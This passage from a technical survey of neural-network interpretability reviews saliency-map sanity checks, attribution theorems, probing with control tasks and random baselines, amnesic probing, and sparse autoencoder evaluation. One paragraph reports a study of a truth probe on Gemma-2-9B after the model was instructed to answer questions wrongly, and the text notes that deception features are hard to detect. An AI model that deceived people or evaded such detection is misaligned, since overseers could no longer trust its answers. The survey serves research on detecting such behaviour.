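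In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, were scrambled. A rank correlation that took the signs into account fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies by the input. A random number times a large pixel value is usually larger in magnitude than a random number times a value near zero, so the map still shows the shapes in the photograph.

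A correct map can also stay the same when a trained network is replaced with a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Both networks may respond to it, and a correct map would then highlight it in both cases. To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on something that a random one would not single out. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of objects, in this case the espresso. Maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

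The evidence is mainly example maps from a few simple tasks. These examples refute the idea that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on the network, but they don't show that the maps are usually right.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that a method that drew fresh random dots every time would score extremely well on these checks, because two unrelated patterns of noise hardly resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

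Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes stayed closely correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

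They also tested the methods by blurring the highest-scoring patches of an image and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. On this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

The weight-randomisation test therefore works only as a yes-or-no check, which is how Binder and colleagues recommend using it. If a map stays the same when the network's outputs have changed completely, it can't explain what distinguishes the trained network from the random one on those images, though the same method may still work on another task. A pass means only that the map changed, and a method that drew random dots would also pass. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as evidence that a map is correct, which the test can't provide. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied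 the test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

### Different maps for images that look the same

Small changes to the image can also alter the map, even when the network stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) adjusted an image's pixels step by step to make its map as different as possible, for instance by moving the centre of the highlighted area. They limited the change to each pixel so that people would not notice it, and kept only altered images to which the network still gave the original label. The maps for the original and altered images could still be very different. This happened with plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third method called DeepLIFT. In medicine, such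 a change could matter even if the diagnosis were correct, because a doctor might use the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that one can make a map of important inputs match an arbitrary target picture while all the class probabilities stay approximately the same. It traces the problem to curvature. The inputs for which a network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output.

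If the gradient changes direction that quickly, each map in such a pair may describe it correctly at its own point. But readers usually want to know why the network recognised the object in the photograph, and the gradient at a single point may be too local to tell them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats manipulated maps as a case of several explanations fitting equally well. That is fair if people take the map as an explanation of the output, though the gradient has only one value at each point. The altered images came from a deliberate search, so they show that large changes are possible but not how often they happen by accident.

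### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a classifier depends on a watermark in its X-rays. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

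The theorem makes two assumptions about the method:

- It is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the (average) output at the baseline.
- It is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any given way within that range and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet the second assumption.

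Now suppose that someone sees only the map and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Let p be the chance of answering correctly when the output would rise, and q the chance when it would fall, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, and so does always answering "rise", with 1 + 0.

An example with a single input, x = 2, and a baseline of 0 shows why. Model A computes x/2, while Model B computes 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both models. But if x increases slightly from 2, A's output rises and B's falls. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behavior near the input fixed and changes the function further away until the score takes any chosen value.

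A score of zero is no safer to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not justify this conclusion, though it may still be true.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and found the right answers by changing one input at a time and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including plain gradients and LIME, the method that showed the wolf-and-husky classifier was relying on snow. On images, every method was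 close to chance. But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, and people usually read a heat map by region, so we can't conclude much from them about whether the maps pick out the right region.

Despite the theorem, all the usual methods give correct answers for linear models, and the gradient is reliable if the change to the input is small enough. For larger changes, one can alter the input and run the network many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. About 20,000 runs could detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together, so this works for a specific question, such as whether a small watermark matters,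 but not for a whole photograph.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose that income and spending rise and fall together. A model may rely mostly on income, then mostly on spending after it is retrained, and predict equally well both times. A ranking of inputs by importance must then change too, or be wrong about one of the two versions, unless it leaves those two inputs unranked. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line argument.

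### Deleting the important inputs

Researchers also grade whole maps by changing the input directly. In a deletion test, they replace the map's highest-scoring pixels with something neutral, a few at a time, and record how quickly the network's score for the class falls. The faster it falls, the better the map's grade. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first.

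Testing a map by greying out parts of a photograph has a weakness, because the altered image is unlike anything the network was trained on. The network's score may fall because the grey areas removed evidence, or just because the image is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues could not separate these effects from faults in the attribution method, so they designed a method from mathematical requirements instead.

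Retraining helps with this problem. Evaluators delete the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, train a new network on what remains, and measure its accuracy. The new network was trained on images with holes, so a loss of accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels carried useful information. But the map was supposed to explain the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original classifier detected pneumonia only from the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and a correct map highlighted the token. After deletion, the new network might learn to recognise the hospital from another feature and be just as accurate, which would make the correct map seem wrong. The shape of the hole can also reveal what was deleted.

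If the network isn't retrained, the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement.

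They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. When the test sets deleted inputs to zero, the best methods include integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. When it adds uniform random noise to them instead, the plain gradient is among the best. For example, take F = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ seems more important. But a small increase in x₁ changes the output three times as much as the same increase in x₂. Tests with the two replacements measure different things, much as the gradient and integrated gradients do. This also weakens the case for guided backpropagation, since it beat the plain gradient in a test that used blurred patches.

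Good replacement pixels would remove information without making the image strange, but Picard and colleagues found that the usual choices do better on one aim by doing worse on the other. Even an image made entirely of replacement pixels often led the network to predict some class with confidence. Insertion tests gave more consistent rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. Filling the gaps with realistic scenery doesn't solve the problem either, because it can restore the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator may fill the gap with snow again.

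Their solution is to synthesise a replacement image for each network that brings the activations just before the output layer as close to zero as possible. This image removed more information for a given amount of strangeness than the alternatives did. But Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process images made by this kind of synthesis very differently from photographs, so the replacement needs more checking before anyone treats it as neutral.

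### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on how to tell a good map from a bad one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The paper notes that when a map highlights something unexpected, people can't tell from the map whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. With so many measures, someone promoting a new method can probably find one on which it does well. Experiments with deliberately planted faults give firmer evidence about whether maps help people find real faults.

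Some researchers design networks that produce a map as part of calculating the prediction, instead of trying to improve maps of finished networks. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that any map computed after the fact is a rationalisation, because most networks never calculate a score for each input on the way to an answer. Their network computes a coefficient for every pixel, multiplies each pixel by its coefficient, and adds up the results to get the prediction. These coefficients make up the map.

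This removes the doubt about whether the scores produce the output, but not about what they mean. One version of the design classified simple shapes very accurately, but its maps located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The coefficients can also depend on parts of the image that they don't highlight. For example, a network might give high coefficients to a cat's pixels because it has detected a litter box beside the cat, and the map would show only the cat.

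## Probes: information that is present but may not be used

Probes read the activations inside the network, whereas attribution maps score parts of the input. As in the example of the night-time photographs, an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Researchers need further tests to find out whether the network computed that information and whether it uses it.

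### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Run the sentences through the model and record the activations for each word at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
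4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

A linear probe has a list of weights *a* and a bias *b* for each label. If *h* is the list of activations for a word, then

score of a label = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + b

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Researchers keep probes simple because, if the activations preserve the whole sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to compute almost anything about the sentence, whether or not the model does.

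### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always have tag 17, for example. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then define

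selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could memorise almost any tagging of the vocabulary, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the extra layer to ten neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

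Selectivity can also change the conclusion about a layer. Linear probes predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from a version with untrained layers. Those accuracies alone suggest that training achieved almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Individual words were harder to recognise from the trained layer, yet the probe predicted their parts of speech just as well. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied on something ELMo had learned about grammar.

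Control tasks have a weakness, because a probe's score on the random tags depends on how easily it can recognise words from the activations as well as on how much it can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although other experiments had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing similar probes on the same activations than for comparing different layers or different kinds of probe.

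### Properties that the task does not need

Even a very selective probe can detect information that is useless to the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help the networks classify these pairs because it never varied.

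They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time on one of these networks and 82.9% of the time on a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information was present before training on the task began. The networks started with word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) taken from an earlier system trained on other text. When the researchers used random embeddings instead, the tense probe's accuracy on one type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

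In an artificial version of the experiment, researchers trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half the strings at random, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training apparently does little to remove irrelevant information from a network with spare capacity.

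### A significance test with random networks

A simple probe can predict whether a film review is favourable even from a BERT with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a probe's result with results from random networks:

1. Choose a statistic *T* that measures success, such as the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and calculate it for the trained network.
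2. Build *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train a new probe on each random network in exactly the same way, and calculate *T* for each.
4. Count how many of the random networks did at least as well as the trained one.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

With *B* = 20 random networks, if none matches the trained one, p = 1/21, about 0.048. If one does, p = 2/21, about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would rank first one time in 21. The test is valid for any *B*, but a larger *B* allows smaller p-values. With *B* = 100, the smallest is 1/101, about 0.0099.

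Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also recommend comparing trained models with the same models at their random initialization, since patterns in the data can otherwise be mistaken for computation. Similar comparisons are possible for sparse autoencoders and circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three properties, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference.

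The part-of-speech test used 500 sentences and the activations for individual words. The probes did best in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier research. Only those layers gave significantly better results than the random networks, and the margin was much smaller than the margin over always guessing the most common tag.

In the third experiment, the researchers looked for a map of the world in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They averaged its activations over each place name and trained probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude from the averages. For the random baseline here, they randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word embeddings. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and probes on the output of the last random layer reached about 0.38.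 In the final layers, probes on the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support this, a probe on the trained layers must score higher than a probe on the embeddings, and not only higher than one on random layers. Random layers damage the information they receive, so even layers that only copied the embeddings forward would beat them, with an R² of about 0.45 against 0.38.

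A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. "The" has the same part of speech almost everywhere, and a probe can learn that from any activations that distinguish "the" from other words, including those of a random network. The researchers therefore warn against reading their result as evidence that most of BERT's layers lack part-of-speech information. Claims about learning depend on how much better a probe does on the trained network than on the random ones. Properties that a probe cannot easily read from individual words would better test what the layers compute.

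The right comparison depends on the question:

- Randomising all the weights, including the embeddings, tests whether training made the property easier to read.
- Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings tests whether the trained layers preserve or add to what the embeddings contain better than random ones do.
- Shuffling the labels, for instance by assigning "favourable" and "unfavourable" to the reviews at random, tests whether the activations have any relationship to the labels. Even a random BERT could pass this test.

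### Negative results on attention and word properties

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger et al., January 2026) reports that two other popular ways of reading meaning from language models failed its checks. One uses attention, the step in which a model updates its activations for one word by mixing in information from other words, with a weight for each. If the weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" is large, researchers may infer that the model has connected the breed with the species. But by the middle layers, the activations at a word's position combine information from many words and look much less like the original embedding. The attention patterns also looked linguistically sensible even after the team shuffled the embeddings or swapped positions. The paper gives no figures for these observations, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is.

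The other method, property inference, resembles a probe for many properties at once. It uses a word's embedding to predict which properties people list for the thing the word names, such as "has four legs". On one collection of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When given the correct lists of properties instead of the embeddings, the method scored only 0.27, so 0.25 is close to the best it can do.

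The method scored 0.25 on the real properties and 0.10 when Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the properties among the concepts. That is less than half the original score, although they describe shuffled properties as nearly as predictable as real ones. Completely random values scored only 0.01, so some of the method's success does come from the statistical form of the lists, such as how few properties each concept has. When they replaced the correct categories with random ones, as if a dog were a kind of vehicle, the score fell only to 0.23. This suggests that a good overall score is poor evidence that a model represents categories, although a large drop was never likely because they left all the other properties intact.

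### Removing the property

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it used. For a direction *w* of length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w · h) w

where w · h multiplies matching numbers and adds the products. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4), and nothing remains in the direction of *w*. They then trained another probe on the new activations, removed its directions too, and continued until a linear probe could do no better than guess the commonest label. Finally, they let BERT predict words from what was left.

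Any damage to the activations might make BERT worse, so "Amnesic Probing" also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. It then supplied the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the last step to see whether accuracy recovered.

When the input included the word BERT had to predict, BERT was right 94.1% of the time. Removing information about broad parts of speech from its internal representations lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, which is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. A probe could also identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy, which was then 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would lower BERT's accuracy, though six is too few to establish much.

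The finding about phrase boundaries is also not clear-cut. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and when the experimenters hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also have used the boundaries in an earlier layer.

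The main weakness of amnesic probing is that it can remove far too much. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers. To remove grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions, leaving BERT almost nothing to use. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing grammatical relations reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it further, to 4.7%. The drop in accuracy was therefore not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

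They then tried mean projection, which removes fewer directions. For each of the 41 kinds of relation, it removes one direction, which runs from the average activations of all other words to the average for words with that relation. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after the removal of 41 random directions. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. Both results suggest that BERT does use grammatical relations. But the estimated drop in accuracy from removing them is 15 percentage points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

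*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between completeness (C), which is how fully the intervention changes the chosen property, and selectivity (S), which here means how well it leaves other properties alone. It combines them as

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Completeness and selectivity both run from 0 to 1. An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. High scores on both may be hard to achieve. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gave some weight to features other than the intended one, even under conditions chosen to favour it. Removing tense, for example, might also remove traces of words like "yesterday". If removing a property has no effect, the network may still be using it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

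### Readable and used at the same time

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small language models on nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task in which they could calculate every relevant property exactly. Predicting the next closing bracket requires finding the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read how many brackets were open, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points. Further interventions indicated that the directions the probes used help steer attention to the right place, so it would be too strong to call the number of open brackets unused.

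Larger models differ in how much the information a probe can read affects their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent which broader category something belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions that revealed the category also influenced the output fairly strongly, whereas in Qwen3 14B they often revealed it reasonably well but had little influence. Probes can also fail to show which layer matters most for a property. In Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe reached its maximum accuracy at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at one layer.

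Developers may want to use probes to detect deception, so it is important to know what such probes respond to. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

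Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers, averaged over five repetitions. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. On statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Some difference was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the features on both lists partly for their influence on the answer. Features that ranked highly only for the probe still affected the answers more than random ones did, but the size of a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much it influenced the model's answers.

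## Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

A probe can find only the property a researcher trained it to find, such as tense or truth. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate features at once, without labelled examples. Researchers hoped to find the features the network uses, but the usual measures of a good autoencoder are poor tests of whether they did.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

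Let *h* be the list of activations at one place in a language model as it processes one token. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of *m* entries, usually many more than there are numbers in *h*. Each entry *j* has an encoder direction eⱼ, which determines when the entry is active:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + cⱼ)

Here cⱼ is a learned bias and zⱼ is the entry's activation. Each entry also has a decoder direction dⱼ, which is what it adds to the reconstruction ĥ:

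ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts all the directions and biases to lower

loss = average of [ |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) ]

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the activations, weighted by λ, that pushes most of them to zero. The decoder directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A popular design called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

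This should work because, in superposition, only a few of the overlapping features are present at a time. In the earlier example with two neurons, feature B alone gave the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains B's direction can reconstruct these with one active entry, while a dictionary whose directions run along the two neurons' axes needs two. So a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well with very few active entries seems likely to contain the features' directions.

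Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation list is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed set, and that these directions are distinct enough and occur in rich enough combinations. Any dictionary smaller than that set that still describes every list exactly must use at least 2*K* entries for some lists. They compare this to someone who looks out of the window each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for "sidewalk-and-tree" would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk".

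The theorem is about exact descriptions, but real autoencoders only approximate the activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can partly predict the reconstruction errors from the original activations, so the dictionary is missing something systematic. Making the dictionary larger reduces the error, but at the extreme it would have one entry for each piece of data and explain nothing.

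### Synthetic data with known features

No one knows a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four current autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

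They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of *h* from its mean)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. Recovery was measured by matching each true feature to the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

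In the easier version, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it enforces its limit on active features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK only limits the total across a batch.

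In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Comparing explained variance therefore would not have shown that TopK recovered far more features.

Nearly all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. This makes the low percentages less surprising, because feature frequencies in this experiment were very uneven. The most common 8% of features account for just over half of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing a rare feature hardly raises the average error, but someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour may care most about a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens.

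The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. They warn that TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, and the next experiment supports this warning.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For the second experiment, they trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries for 2,304 activations. For comparison, they trained three versions with a handicap:

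- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions did.
- In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

If the usual measures detect real features, the ordinary autoencoder should have done far better than these. Korznikov and colleagues used four measures: explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. To measure interpretability, they had a language model read up to 15 texts that strongly activated an entry and write a description. Another model then used the description to try to pick out the 50 texts that activated the entry from a set of 100. For probing, they chose the single entry that best distinguished texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and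 measured how accurately it predicted that property. For editing, they took the entries active on "Paris" and replaced some of their activations with those from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

The fully trained version scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the best handicapped version 0.87. These are the other results for BatchTopK, with about 160 entries active at a time:

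| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. This somewhat overstates the baselines' performance, because the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. No single baseline came close to the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two models and several layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

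The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction that starts at *r* can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, where *f* is any direction at right angles to *r*. Its cosine similarity to *f* is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The limit prevents decoder directions from matching a feature exactly, but they can still move a long way towards it. In every version, at least half of the autoencoder also trained without constraints.

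Even so, the results count against the measures. An interpretability score of 0.90 isn't enough to show that a dictionary contains the network's own features when a dictionary with directions held near random values scores almost as well. The probing test is also weak because it picks the best of 73,728 entries, and some of them will match almost any property by chance, much as 16 voxels in the dead salmon passed a lenient threshold.

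The experiment doesn't show that the trained entries are wrong. A dictionary could contain many real features and still score only slightly higher than the handicapped versions, because these measures are barely sensitive to the difference. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say they are criticizing how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not judging sparse autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the difference in scores on each measure.

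### Random networks and different random starts

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, then had a language model describe 100 entries from each autoencoder. To score a description, they marked words in a text and asked a model whether these were the words that activated the entry.

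In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of entries from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control where the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the entries from random networks, like the probes on a random BERT, mostly detect which words are in the text. The description "the word rabbit" can then be correct even though the network has learned nothing.

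Heap and colleagues did find a simple measure that separated trained models from random ones, which was how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the entries there stood for more abstract things. In random models, most entries at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average description scores fail to show what more autoencoders find in trained models.

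If a dictionary contained the network's own features, training it again should give roughly the same dictionary. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of each pair as closely as possible and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 entries when trained on a small Pythia model, and 30% of their 131,000 entries when trained on Llama 3 8B.

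Even with nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these entries were easily interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar entry in another run was unrelated to them. So an interpretable entry may result from the random start, and a single run will miss interpretable entries that another would have found.

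Results varied less between runs for older autoencoders with the activity penalty than for TopK ones, and less for smaller dictionaries than for larger ones. TopK was the best design at recovering known features, but it was among the less stable on real activations. Stability is useful evidence but not proof, because every run may contain the same error.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is a mistake that can lower a sparse autoencoder's training loss. Suppose a network has one feature for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion", at right angles to each other. On "lion", both are present with strength 1. A correct dictionary has two active entries, and their activations add up to 2. If the decoder direction of the "lion" entry instead points halfway between the two features, that entry alone reconstructs the network's activations perfectly, with an activation of √2,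 or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower and fewer entries are active, while the error is still zero.

The "begins with L" entry therefore stays inactive on "lion" but activates normally on "lamp" and "lemon". Someone who reads the texts that activate it will see only words beginning with L and find nothing wrong. To find the exception, they have to look for words that should activate the entry but don't. This is easy for spelling, because a word list gives the right answers, but no such list exists for something like deception.

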